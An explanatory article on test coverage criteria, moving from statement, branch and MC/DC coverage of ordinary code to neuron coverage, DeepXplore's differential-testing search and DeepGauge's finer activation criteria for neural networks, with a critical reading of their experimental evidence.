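# Neuron coverage and other internal-state coverage criteria for testing neural networks

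## What test coverage means in ordinary software

Coverage criteria for neural networks measure how much of a network's internal activity a set of tests has exercised. Researchers have proposed them since 2017, by analogy with code coverage, which measures how much of a program its tests have run. A low score indicates that the tests have missed parts of the system. The value of a high score is much less clear. Software engineers were already debating it for ordinary programs when the first criterion for networks appeared, and the later debate about networks has been largely similar.

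### Tests, faults and oracles

A test suite is a set of inputs used to check a system for faults. In a program, a fault is a mistake in the code that causes wrong behavior. In a neural network, the word means the wrong behavior itself, because there is no faulty line to point to. Testing also requires an oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output on each test is right. The oracle can be a written specification, an older version of the program or a person looking at the screen.

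A coverage criterion is a rule for listing the things a test suite should exercise and measuring the share it has exercised. Each item on the list is a coverage unit, such as a line of code or one outcome of a yes-or-no decision. Testers use coverage because, outside an experiment, they can't measure what share of the system's faults a test suite finds. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) points out that the set of faults in a program is usually unknowable.

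### Three criteria on a five-line program

Suppose a cinema charges 5 to members and to children under 12, and 10 to everyone else:

```
def ticket_price(age, member):
    price = 10
    if age < 12 or member:
        price = 5
    return price
```

Statement coverage is the share of executable lines that the tests run. A single test, for an eight-year-old who is not a member, reaches 100 percent because it runs every line of this program.

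Branch coverage, called decision coverage in aviation, requires each decision to come out both true and false. The decision here is the whole expression on the third line. The eight-year-old makes it true, so the suite needs a second test, such as one with a 40-year-old non-member, to make it false. If the programmer forgot to type "or member", both tests would still pass. In *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, written for NASA, Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) motivate a stricter rule by pointing out that two such tests give the same results for the decision "A or B" as for the decision "A".

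The stricter rule, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires the tests to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. The ticket program has two conditions, so the suite needs a third test, a 40-year-old member. The two adults differ only in membership and the two non-members differ only in age, so comparing each pair isolates the effect of one condition. The third test also exposes the forgotten "or member", because the program charges the member 10.

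| Test | age < 12 | member | Correct price | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 8, non-member | true | false | 5 | statement, branch, MC/DC |
| Age 40, non-member | false | false | 10 | branch, MC/DC |
| Age 40, member | false | true | 5 | MC/DC |
| Age 8, member | true | true | 5 | only if every combination must run |

With n conditions, MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests, while running every combination takes 2ⁿ. For the cinema example, that means three tests instead of four. Real code can have many more conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues report that the software of five airborne units contained two expressions with 36 or more conditions. Running every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC might need as few as 37 tests.

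Regulators have written these criteria into their rules. DO-178B, the aviation guidance that Hayhurst and colleagues describe, requires statement coverage for software at criticality levels A to C, branch coverage for levels A and B, and MC/DC only for level A. NASA requires 100 percent MC/DC for its safety-critical code and lists similar standards for cars and nuclear plants.

### Running the code is necessary but not sufficient

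Measuring coverage can help testers find bugs that random testing will almost never hit. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), who introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore*, give the example of a program that misbehaves only when its input is 0xdeadbeef (3,735,928,559 in decimal). If the input can be any 32-bit number, a random test has about one chance in 4.3 billion of triggering the bug, and a million random tests will very probably miss it. A coverage report would show that the branch with the bug has never run. A tester could then read the condition that guards the branch and write the missing test.

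But a test can run a faulty line and still pass. If the cinema's management had meant "12 and under", the code should have had `<=` where it has `<`, yet all four tests in the table would still pass, including the one that MC/DC does not need. Only a test with a 12-year-old non-member would reveal the mistake. To find a fault, a test has to run the faulty code on a value for which the code goes wrong, and the oracle then has to detect the wrong result. Coverage measures only whether the code was run. Some developers' tests barely have an oracle. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) remark in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that certain tests check only that the program does not crash.

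Coverage also cannot reveal missing code. If the management had also wanted free entry for babies and the programmer had forgotten it, the coverage report would have no line to mark as unexecuted. This is why the aviation rules require engineers to write their tests from the requirements and measure coverage afterwards. Hayhurst and colleagues warn that someone who writes tests by reading the code will tend to take whatever it does as the expected result. They treat a gap in coverage as a reason to investigate, since the tests may be too thin or the program may contain a function that nobody asked for.

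### What makes something a coverage criterion

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) sets out three properties that a coverage criterion should have. Adding tests must never lower the score, the order in which the tests run must not affect it, and it must have a known maximum so that testers can tell when to stop.

Statement and branch coverage have all three properties because of how they are calculated. Let U be the set of all units, and let C(t) be the set of units that test t exercises. A suite's coverage is the size of the union of its C(t) sets, divided by the size of U. Adding tests never shrinks the union, the order of the tests doesn't affect it, and it can't be larger than U. MC/DC differs slightly because covering a condition takes a pair of tests, but adding more tests leaves that pair in the suite, so the condition stays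 covered.

It is easy to invent a plausible coverage measure that can fall when tests are added. Kim and colleagues give the example of variance, a standard measure of spread. If two tests produce the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests that produce 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

The known maximum matters because testers have no other natural place to stop. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014) pose "Can I stop testing?" as the first of five questions in *Coverage and its Discontents*, and Hayhurst and colleagues describe coverage as providing a rule for when to stop. In practice the maximum can be out of reach. For instance, some logical expressions contain a condition that cannot affect the outcome independently, so no test suite can achieve full MC/DC on them. Reaching 100 percent means only that the tests have covered every item on the list. Whether suites that cover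 more items find more faults is an empirical question.

### Inozemtseva and Holmes, and the replies

The best-known attempt to answer this question is *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014). Of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed, eight had found some link between coverage and fault-finding that did not depend on the number of tests, but most had used small programs. Inozemtseva and Holmes used five large Java programs, each with roughly 80,000 to 724,000 lines of code and 628 to 7,947 tests written by its developers. From each program's tests they drew 1,000 random suites at each of several sizes (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on), for a total of 31,000 suites across the five programs.

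They measured fault-finding with mutants, which are copies of a program with one small deliberate change, such as a reversed condition. A suite "kills" a mutant if a test fails on it. Each suite's raw score is the share of all mutants that it killed. Its normalized score counts only mutants in code that the suite ran, so it measures how thoroughly the tests check the code they reach. They excluded mutants that the developers' full suite could not kill, assuming that the change had made no difference to the program's behavior. This excluded up to 35 percent of a program's mutants, and the assumption is surely wrong for some of them.

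When the researchers ignored the size of the suites, coverage tracked the raw score closely, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 means that the two put the suites in the same order) between 0.79 and 0.95. The correlation with the normalized score was 0.50 to 0.84 for four of the programs and −0.35 for the fifth, a database called HSQLDB, where the suites with higher coverage ran a lot of code without checking much of it.

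However, a suite with more tests will run more code and kill more mutants, so size alone could produce a correlation. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore compared only suites of equal size, and every correlation fell. For the date library Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, the correlation with the raw score fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size. Across the five programs, the correlations were generally low for the normalized score and moderate for the raw one. Statement, branch and modified condition coverage (a more demanding relative of MC/DC) ranked the suites almost identically, so stricter criteria did not help. Inozemtseva and Holmes advised using coverage to find under-tested code, not as a target.

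The title slightly overstates the data. A normalized score removes the credit a suite earns by reaching more code, which is the main benefit coverage could be expected to provide. With the raw score, a moderate correlation often remained. Still, the study is strong evidence against treating a coverage percentage as a grade. It also reached readers well outside software research, and by 2015 people were debating it on Hacker News and Reddit. A mutation testing researcher's reply, *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite Effectiveness?* (2015), summarized the study's message as saying that coverage adds little beyond the number of tests.

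*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (Gopinath and colleagues, 2014), presented at the same conference, seemed to contradict this. Gopinath and colleagues studied a large set of open-source Java projects, using each project's own suite as one data point. They argued that developers seldom compare many suites for one program and instead want to know whether the one they have is any good. Statement coverage predicted mutant kills better than the supposedly stronger criteria did, and adding the number of tests to the model did not improve the prediction. Inozemtseva and Holmes questioned the result about the number of tests, because coverage and suite size are so closely correlated that a regression may not be able to separate their effects.

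Six years later, Gopinath and Holmes both worked with Chen and colleagues to try to settle the matter. Their main objection to the 2014 design was that it ignored why test suites differ in size. Developers write tests to exercise a feature or reproduce a bug, not to reach a set number. If wanting to cover more code leads them to write more tests, then comparing only suites of equal size removes part of the effect being studied.

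They also raise a statistical problem. A correlation between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a suite finds a particular fault, cannot reach 1, so even a perfect relationship can produce a moderate correlation. For normally distributed scores, the maximum is about 0.8 when half the suites find the fault and 0.58 when one in ten or nine in ten do. This most affects studies that examine one real fault at a time. Inozemtseva and Holmes scored each suite against thousands of mutants, so the limit does not apply directly to their numbers.

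Chen and colleagues then ran their own comparison on 231 real faults from open-source Java programs. They built suites by drawing tests at random and keeping only those that covered something new, then compared these suites with purely random ones of the same size. The suites chosen for coverage were more likely to expose the fault. They also did at least as well as suites chosen to kill mutants, until there was no new code left to cover. But when the team cut suites that found the fault down to the tests needed for full coverage, many no longer found it.

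I think these results fit together better than the titles suggest.

 Coverage is a decent guide to which test to add next, and a poor measure of whether the finished suite is good.

### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from small units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With this function, a neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 outputs 1 on the inputs 4 and 1, because the sum is 1. On the inputs 4 and 3 the sum is −1, so it outputs 0. A neuron's output on a given input is called its activation. In a network that sorts pictures, the first layer receives the pixel values and the last produces a score for each possible label, such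 as "car" or "face".

A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets a neural network's weights. It runs the network on many examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. The code that carries out the multiplications is short and runs almost the same way for every input, so code coverage is useless for neural networks. For most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single randomly picked input ran 100 percent of the code.

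A neural network's activations do vary from input to input. The simplest way to turn them into coverage units is to pick a threshold and count a neuron as exercised once its activation exceeds it. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that exceed the threshold on at least one test. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) explicitly compare their doubts about neuron coverage to Inozemtseva and Holmes's doubts about code coverage.

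The US standards institute NIST (2025) has collected the terms used by people who test networks for safety and security in a glossary. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make the model get it wrong. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. A jailbreak prompt gets a language model, a network that produces text, to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse.

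## Neuron coverage and the DeepXplore method

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a replacement for line coverage, which reaches its maximum almost at once on a neural network. In their comparison, ten random test inputs ran every line of code for each of 15 networks, but neuron coverage on the same inputs, with the threshold at 0.75, never exceeded 34 percent. It ranged from 25.7 to 33.1 percent for three networks that classify handwritten digits, and from 0.3 to 1.5 percent for three much larger ones that classify photographs.

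Pei and colleagues concluded that neuron coverage measures how comprehensive a test suite is better than code coverage does, but their comparison doesn't fully support this. Ten inputs reached full code coverage without reaching full neuron coverage, yet a measure can be hard to maximize for reasons unrelated to faults. How far the inputs fall short of full neuron coverage also depends on what counts as an activated neuron.

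### The definition

Let N be the set of neurons in the network, T the test suite, out(n, x) the output of neuron n on input x, and t the threshold. Then

NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

The formula in the DeepXplore paper has "for all x in T" where the formula given here has "for at least one". This must be a mistake, because the paper's description of its experiments uses "at least one", as do later papers such as *RobOT* (2021). The difference matters a good deal, as an example from the DeepXplore paper shows.

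The example is a toy eight-neuron network that sorts pictures into cars and faces. With the threshold at 0, a picture of a red car activates five of the eight neurons, so the coverage of this one-picture suite is 5/8, or 62.5 percent. If a picture of a face activates the other three neurons and two of the first five, the two pictures together cover all eight, and coverage rises to 100 percent. Under the printed formula, only the two shared neurons would count, so adding the second picture would cut coverage from 62.5 to 25 percent. This would break the rule that adding tests must never lower a coverage score.

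Pei and colleagues use the same toy network to explain why coverage should help. Each of its neurons detects something a person can name, such as a nose or a color. Suppose the network mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. Random test pictures will almost never reveal the mistake, because red noses are rare.

The red nose is a good example of a rare case that triggers a fault, but neuron coverage would not reveal that the tests miss it. The red car activates the "red" neuron and an ordinary face activates the "nose" neuron, so both count as covered before anyone has tested a red nose. The criterion counts neurons one at a time, so it misses faults that depend on a combination. Foretellix's *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems* (2017), a blog post, quotes the DeepXplore authors' replies to its questions and reports that they were thinking about extending neuron coverage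 to paths through several neurons. The post builds on this idea and suggests also covering combinations such as "car and dog". All of this assumes that a neuron stands for one nameable thing, which is doubtful.

### Scaling, thresholds and what counts as a neuron

A single threshold on the raw outputs would treat layers unequally. The outputs of a hidden layer (any layer between the input and the final answer) can be arbitrarily large, while those of the final layer usually lie between 0 and 1. DeepXplore therefore rescales the outputs first. For each input, and separately within each layer, it computes

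scaled output = (output − lowest in the layer) / (highest in the layer − lowest in the layer)

Suppose the three neurons of a layer output 0, 2 and 4 on one image. Their scaled outputs are 0, 0.5 and 1, and only the third neuron passes a threshold of 0.75. On a second image they output 0, 2 and 2. The middle neuron still outputs 2, but its scaled output is now 1, so it counts as activated.

*DeepGauge* (2018), which proposed a rival set of criteria, objects to this scaling because the same scaled value means different things on different inputs. It also objects to using one threshold for all neurons, because some neurons' outputs barely vary around a high average while others' are always small. On every input, the first kind may exceed a threshold that the second kind never reaches.

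Neuron coverage depends so heavily on the activation threshold that a score means little without it. When Pei and colleagues ran all 10,000 images of the standard test set through LeNet-1, the smallest of the digit networks, coverage reached only 57.7 percent at a threshold of 0.75. Sekhon (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, ran DeepXplore's published code with the threshold at 0 and reached 100 percent on the same type of network with two inputs. Most inputs activated every neuron. After coverage reached its maximum, the tool still found many more inputs on which the networks disagreed.

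The number of neurons in a network depends on how they are counted. LeNet-1 has 52 neurons by DeepXplore's count and 3,350 in *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2023). Image networks apply the same small filter at every position in a picture, producing a grid of outputs called a feature map. DeepXplore averages each feature map and counts it as one neuron. Counting each position separately gives many more neurons and can give a different coverage percentage for the same tests.

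### Other models as the oracle

Coverage doesn't show whether an output is wrong, so DeepXplore also needs an oracle. Having people label every generated test would be slow, and some tasks are hard even for experts. Pei and colleagues point out that a security professional can hardly judge whether a program is malicious without running it.

DeepXplore uses differential testing. Engineers run several programs that do the same job on the same input and treat any disagreement as a sign that at least one of them is wrong. They had already tested C compilers and PDF viewers this way. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) classifies differential testing as a pseudo-oracle, a substitute for a trusted reference when none exists. DeepXplore records a fault when at least one model gives a different answer from the others on a generated input. If one self-driving system turns left where the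 others turn right, that counts as a fault, and nobody has to label the correct direction.

This oracle needs at least two models for the same task, and it misses any mistake they all share. Pei and colleagues thought shared mistakes unlikely, since different teams usually build and train their models independently. Foretellix was less sure, because adversarial examples made for one network often fool others too. Pei and colleagues replied that some errors in their experiments carried over between models but many did not, and that differential testing is meant to find those that don't. Foretellix also doubted that a disagreement always means an error, since a car can sometimes safely turn either way.

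Sekhon saw DeepXplore's oracle make two kinds of error on the digit networks. It recorded correct behavior when all the networks gave the same wrong label, and it flagged some inputs that should have counted as correct. DeepXplore's fault counts are therefore counts of disagreements between the networks, and an unknown share of those disagreements are false alarms.

### The search, step by step

DeepXplore starts from ordinary unlabeled inputs, called seeds, and alters each one until the models disagree about it.

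1. Take a seed that all the models put in the same class, c.
2. Pick one of the models at random. The search will try to change this model's answer and leave the others alone.
3. Pick a neuron that no test has activated so far. (The paper's pseudocode picks one in each model.)
4. Work out how a small change to each part of the input, such as each pixel, would affect the objective described below. This list of effects is the gradient.
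5. Adjust the gradient so that the altered input will stay realistic, then move the input a small step in that direction.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the models disagree. Save the input, update the record of covered neurons and go on to the next seed. Stop once coverage reaches the target.

Training a network uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights, whereas DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and changes the input. The method is called gradient ascent because each step increases the objective. Nothing comparable exists for ordinary programs, whose outputs don't change smoothly with their inputs.

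The objective adds up the two goals. Write Fₖ(x)[c] for the probability that model k gives to class c on input x, j for the model picked in step 2, and fₙ(x) for the output of the neuron picked in step 3. DeepXplore maximizes

(Σ Fₖ(x)[c] over all k ≠ j) − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

The first term keeps the other models confident in the original class. The second lowers the chosen model's confidence in that class, and the third raises the output of the inactive neuron.

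Suppose three models each give a picture a 0.9 probability of being a car, the inactive neuron's output is 0.2, λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0.5. The objective is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. After some steps, the chosen model's probability drops to 0.3, the other two models' probabilities drop to 0.8, and the neuron's output rises to 0.6. The objective is now 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.6. If the only other class is "face", the chosen model now labels the picture a face and DeepXplore saves it.

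Raising the weight λ₁ shifts the search toward changing the chosen model's answer and away from preserving the other models' answers. Raising the weight λ₂ shifts it toward activating new neurons and away from finding disagreements. When λ₂ is 0, neuron coverage has no effect on the search.

### Keeping the inputs realistic

Without limits, the search could turn a photograph into noise. Pei and colleagues therefore restricted it to changes that could plausibly happen. For images they used three kinds of change:

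- lighting, which makes the whole picture lighter or darker
- one small rectangle covering part of the picture, as if someone had blocked the lens
- many tiny black rectangles, to imitate dirt on the lens

For Android apps, DeepXplore's search could only add entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. Removing a permission might break the app, and a "benign" verdict on a broken app would be correct. For PDF files, the search followed existing rules about which properties of a file a person can change.

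The lighting rule adds or subtracts the same amount at every pixel, and it uses the gradient only to decide between the two. The search can therefore vary only the image's overall brightness. That was enough to produce the paper's best-known example, in which a steering network based on Nvidia's DAVE-2 design correctly turned left on a road scene but turned right into the guardrail on a slightly darker version of it.

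### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues evaluated DeepXplore on five datasets, with three networks for each. In their slides, they report the number of disagreements it found from 2,000 seeds, averaged over the three networks, and the neuron coverage before and after using it.

| Task | Neurons per network | Disagreements from 2,000 seeds | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 52 to 268 | 1,289 | 30.5% → 70% |
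| Photographs (ImageNet) | 14,888 to 94,059 | 1,980 | 1% → 69% |
| Steering a car | 844 to 1,560 | 1,839 | 3.2% → 59% |
| Detecting malicious PDFs | 402 to 802 | 1,048 | 18% → 70% |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | 102 to 402 | 2,000 | 18.5% → 40% |

DeepXplore is impressive at finding disagreements. On a laptop, it took less than a second on average to find each one, and nearly every seed produced one for the photograph and Android networks. An ordinary accuracy test would miss these inputs, since the digit networks classified more than 98 percent of the standard test images correctly.

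The coverage column is harder to interpret because, for digits and photographs, the "before" figures equal the average coverage of the ten random inputs in the comparison with line coverage. Pei and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, in which each method had the same number of inputs, equal to 1 percent of the original test set. DeepXplore's inputs covered 34.4 percent more neurons than random test inputs and 33.2 percent more than adversarial examples, averaged over thresholds and networks. Some advantage is unsurprising, since DeepXplore was the only one of the three methods designed to increase neuron coverage.

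In the 2019 magazine version of the paper, Pei and colleagues report that the ordinary test set for the PDF detectors already reaches 100 percent neuron coverage. A tester using coverage as a stopping rule would have stopped there, yet DeepXplore found about a thousand disagreements. When Foretellix raised the general issue in 2017, the authors agreed that full neuron coverage does not guarantee that all possible bugs have been found.

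Pei and colleagues also timed how long DeepXplore took to reach 100 percent neuron coverage. It needed about 7 seconds for the digit networks, 43 to 45 seconds for the photograph networks and up to 196 seconds for the Android ones. For the photograph and steering networks, however, the timings exclude the fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer before. Those layers contain the neurons that are hardest to activate, so 100 percent coverage of these networks means only that the tool activated every neuron in the other layers.

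### Do different inputs activate different neurons?

If neuron coverage tracks how much of a network's learned behavior tests exercise, then inputs that require different behavior should activate different neurons. Pei and colleagues tested this on LeNet-5, a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons. They drew 100 pairs of images showing the same digit and 100 pairs showing different digits, and counted the neurons that both images in a pair activated.

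| Pair | Neurons activated per image | Activated by both |
|---|---|---|
| Same digit | 84.1 | 74.2 |
| Different digits | 83.6 | 45.9 |

Two images of the same digit shared 88 percent of their active neurons, and two images of different digits shared 55 percent, so the set of active neurons carries information about which digit an image shows. This is expected, because the network is trained to distinguish the digits and its last layer has a separate neuron for each one. The overlap between different digits is also well above chance. Two random sets of 84 neurons out of 268 would share about 26, or 31 percent, so many neurons must respond to most digits.

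A test suite with one clear image of each digit would activate a varied set of neurons but might expose no faults. For a tester, the more relevant contrast is between inputs the network gets right and inputs it gets wrong. *DeepGauge* made this comparison and found that neuron coverage was almost the same for the original test images and for the sets with adversarial examples. This held for both digits and photographs, at all four thresholds tried.

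*DeepGauge* treats this as a failure of the criterion. Kim and colleagues see no obvious reason why a suite concentrated on unusual inputs should score higher than one that covers ordinary use broadly. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a bug typically covers less code than a full suite of passing tests. Either way, a tester could not have used neuron coverage to tell which set contained the failures.

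### Retraining on the generated inputs

The inputs DeepXplore generates can also serve as training data. Pei and colleagues trained the three digit-recognition networks on 60,000 images and then added generated images in batches of 100, labeling each by a majority vote of the networks. For comparison, they added the same number of random images or adversarial examples instead. DeepXplore's images improved accuracy by 1 to 3 percent more than the alternatives.

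The upper end of that range is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The digit networks in the main experiments were already 98.3 to 99.0 percent accurate, so they could gain less than two points. A lead of three points would require either a weaker starting network or a rival method that made the network worse. The experiment also tests images produced by the whole method, so it can't separate the effect of neuron coverage from the effect of the search for disagreements.

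The same is true of a second application, finding mislabeled training data. The authors deliberately labeled 30 percent of the 9s in a training set as 1s. They used DeepXplore to generate images that a clean network read as 9 and the corrupted network read as 1, then looked for the most similar training images. This identified 95.6 percent of the mislabeled images. It is a clever use of differential testing that would make sense without neuron coverage.

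### Turning neuron coverage off

One experiment in the paper separates the two through an ablation, which removes one component and measures what changes. Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on the digit networks three times with λ₂ at 0, so that it searched only for disagreements, and three times with λ₂ at 1, so that it also tried to activate new neurons.

| Run | Disagreements without the coverage term | Disagreements with it | Change |
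|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | −11% |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | −14% |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | −10% |

With the coverage term on, DeepXplore found fewer disagreements every time, and neuron coverage rose by only about one percentage point. So on these networks, the search for disagreements reached nearly the same coverage without the term. That search probably also accounts for most of DeepXplore's lead over random inputs in the earlier comparison, at least for the digits.

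The paper's timings also support this. Raising λ₂ from 0.5 to 3 increased the time to the first disagreement on all five datasets, for example from 0.19 to 0.26 seconds for digits and from 0.09 to 0.25 seconds for PDFs. Each change to the input has to serve both goals, and one that activates a neuron may do little to make the models disagree.

Pei and colleagues nevertheless present the ablation as support for neuron coverage. They argue that the coverage term led the tool to find fewer but more varied inputs. A search that only maximizes disagreement can keep finding the same underlying problem in slightly different forms, and the coverage term steers it toward different problems. As evidence, they report that the average pixel distance (the sum of the absolute differences between the pixels of a generated image and those of its seed) went up in all three runs.

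Raw counts can mislead because many failing inputs usually fail for the same reason. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) makes this criticism of later coverage studies. For example, a tool that finds 680 disagreements with 50 causes is more useful than one that finds 789 with 20.

But pixel distance is a poor measure of the number of causes. It measures how far each image has moved from its seed, and two images can move a long way and fail for the same reason. Apart from the gallery of example images, all of the paper's image experiments used only the lighting rule, so each generated digit here is its seed made uniformly lighter or darker. A greater pixel distance then means little more than a greater change in brightness. The coverage term may well have led DeepXplore to more varied faults, but we can't tell from these numbers.

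A better test would group the failures by cause and count the groups. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* approximates this by clustering the inputs a network gets wrong and treating each cluster as one fault. If the 776 disagreements from the first run had fallen into more clusters than the 871 from the other run, that would have directly supported the explanation in the DeepXplore paper.

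In the shorter magazine version, Pei and colleagues omit the ablation but still describe both goals as crucial for thorough testing. By then other researchers were building tools around neuron coverage, but Harel-Canada and colleagues did not examine the coverage term in detail until 2020. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) reports that they too found fewer failing inputs when the search aimed to increase coverage.

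## Dividing activations more finely: ranges, extremes, patterns and pairs

Neuron coverage saturates easily because a neuron stays covered once a single test has activated it. Later tests can push the neuron to other values, or activate it together with its neighbors, without changing the score. This is why Sekhon needed only two inputs to reach 100 percent coverage. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) use neuron coverage in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* as their example of a criterion so weak that it may lead to insufficient testing.

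The obvious remedy is to define more units to cover. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers on the subject. About a third of the criteria it lists for standard networks still measure single neurons, and most of the rest measure whole layers or paths through several layers.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *NPC* that an overly coarse criterion can miss parts of a network's decision logic, while an overly fine one needs a huge number of inputs, many of which exercise almost the same logic.

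### Ranges, extremes and the most active neurons

*DeepGauge* defines five coverage criteria, starting from the training data. The tester runs all of it through the network and records each neuron's lowest and highest output. Values between the two form the neuron's "major function region", and values outside them form its "corner-case region". Because each neuron has its own range, the tester doesn't need one threshold for all of them.

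Let |N| be the number of neurons and k a whole number that the tester picks.

- k-multisection neuron coverage divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections. A test covers a section if it puts the neuron's output there. The score is the number of covered sections divided by k × |N|.
- Neuron boundary coverage gives each neuron two units, one for outputs below its training range and one for outputs above it. The score is the number of covered units divided by 2 × |N|.
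- Strong neuron activation coverage keeps only the upper unit and divides by |N|.
- Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.
- Top-k neuron patterns is a count. For each test, the tester notes which k neurons are most active in every layer, and the score is the number of different results.

Suppose a network has a single layer of three neurons, each with outputs from 0 to 10 on the training data. A tester runs three inputs:

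| Input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 3 |

With five sections, the boundaries fall at 2, 4, 6 and 8. A value on a boundary counts toward the section above it.

| Criterion | What the inputs cover | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 5 | A on input 3, B on inputs 1 and 2, C on input 2 | 3/3 |
| Five-section coverage | three sections of A, two of B, two of C | 7/15 |
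| Boundary coverage | C above its range | 1/6 |
| Strong activation coverage | C above its range | 1/3 |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | B, then C, then A | 3/3 |
| Top-1 patterns | {B}, {C}, {A} | 3 |

A fourth input with activations (3, 9, 5) would not increase neuron coverage, but it would cover three new sections and raise the five-section score to 10/15. The finer criterion can still detect new behavior after neuron coverage has reached its maximum.

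A single test puts each neuron's output in exactly one section unless the output falls outside the range, so almost all single tests have the same k-multisection score, as *DeepGini* (2019) points out. In the example, inputs 1 and 3 each cover 3 of the 15 sections. Testers can use the criterion to compare whole suites, but not to decide which of two inputs is better on its own.

Some boundary units are also impossible to cover. A neuron that outputs zero for negative sums can never go below a training minimum of zero. If A, B and C are all like this, their three lower boundary units can't be covered, so the highest possible score is 50 percent. *DeepGauge* found the lower regions harder to reach than the upper ones in every network except the smallest, and suggests that this type of neuron is the reason.

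### What the DeepGauge measurements show

*DeepGauge* applied the criteria to three networks that classify digits and two that classify photographs, first with ordinary test images and then with adversarial examples added. The table gives results for LeNet-4, a digit network with 148 neurons, and ResNet-50, a photograph network with 94,059. The adversarial examples come from two standard attacks, JSMA for the digits and BIM for the photographs.

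| Criterion | LeNet-4, ordinary | LeNet-4, with JSMA | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, with BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-section coverage | 39.7% | 52.3% | 22.8% | 29.6% |
| Boundary coverage | 9.1% | 16.2% | 4.1% | 11.5% |
| Strong activation coverage | 13.5% | 27.7% | 4.7% | 13.1% |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 62.2% | 66.2% | 26.8% | 29.1% |
| Top-1 patterns | 787 | 1,395 | 4,999 | 9,998 |

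Every score rises, whereas neuron coverage had barely moved. *DeepGauge* concludes that raising these criteria could help to find defects. But the adversarial sets are also twice as large as the ordinary ones, and adding tests can't lower a coverage score. Each test covers at most one section per neuron, so if each neuron has 10,000 sections, 5,000 photographs can cover at most half of them. Adding 5,000 more photographs of any kind would raise that limit to 100 percent. A fair comparison would have measured coverage after adding the same number of ordinary images.

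A third attack, named CW after Carlini and Wagner, also doubled the number of images and was designed to fool the network, but strong activation coverage on LeNet-4 stayed at 13.5 percent. *DeepGauge* attributes this to the smaller changes that CW makes. The extreme-value criteria therefore don't respond only to the number of tests. They also seem to respond to how strongly an attack disturbs the network's activations. An input can make the network fail without pushing any neuron's activation into a range that earlier tests hadn't reached.

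The pattern counts for ResNet-50 show the opposite problem from saturation. The network produced 4,999 different patterns for 5,000 photographs, so counting patterns was almost the same as counting tests.

### Combinations within a layer

None of the percentages above measures which neurons are active together, although faults may depend on this. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with a method that engineers use to test software with many settings. Most faults in such software involve only a few interacting settings, so testers try every combination of two or three settings at a time instead of every combination of all of them.

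Ma and colleagues count a neuron as on if its output is above zero and off otherwise. They list every group of t neurons in the same layer. A pair (t = 2) has four configurations: both off, only the first on, only the second on, and both on. Dense coverage is the share of configurations, across all groups, that the tests produce. Sparse coverage, which is stricter, is the share of groups for which the tests produce every configuration.

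In the three-neuron example, A and B are on for every input, and C is off only for input 1. The pair A and B shows one of its four configurations, and the other two pairs show two each. Dense coverage is 5/12 and sparse coverage is 0/3, even though neuron coverage is complete. Pairs would also help with DeepXplore's red-nose example. If the "red" and "nose" neurons are in the same layer, the "both on" configuration stays uncovered until a test input contains a red nose.

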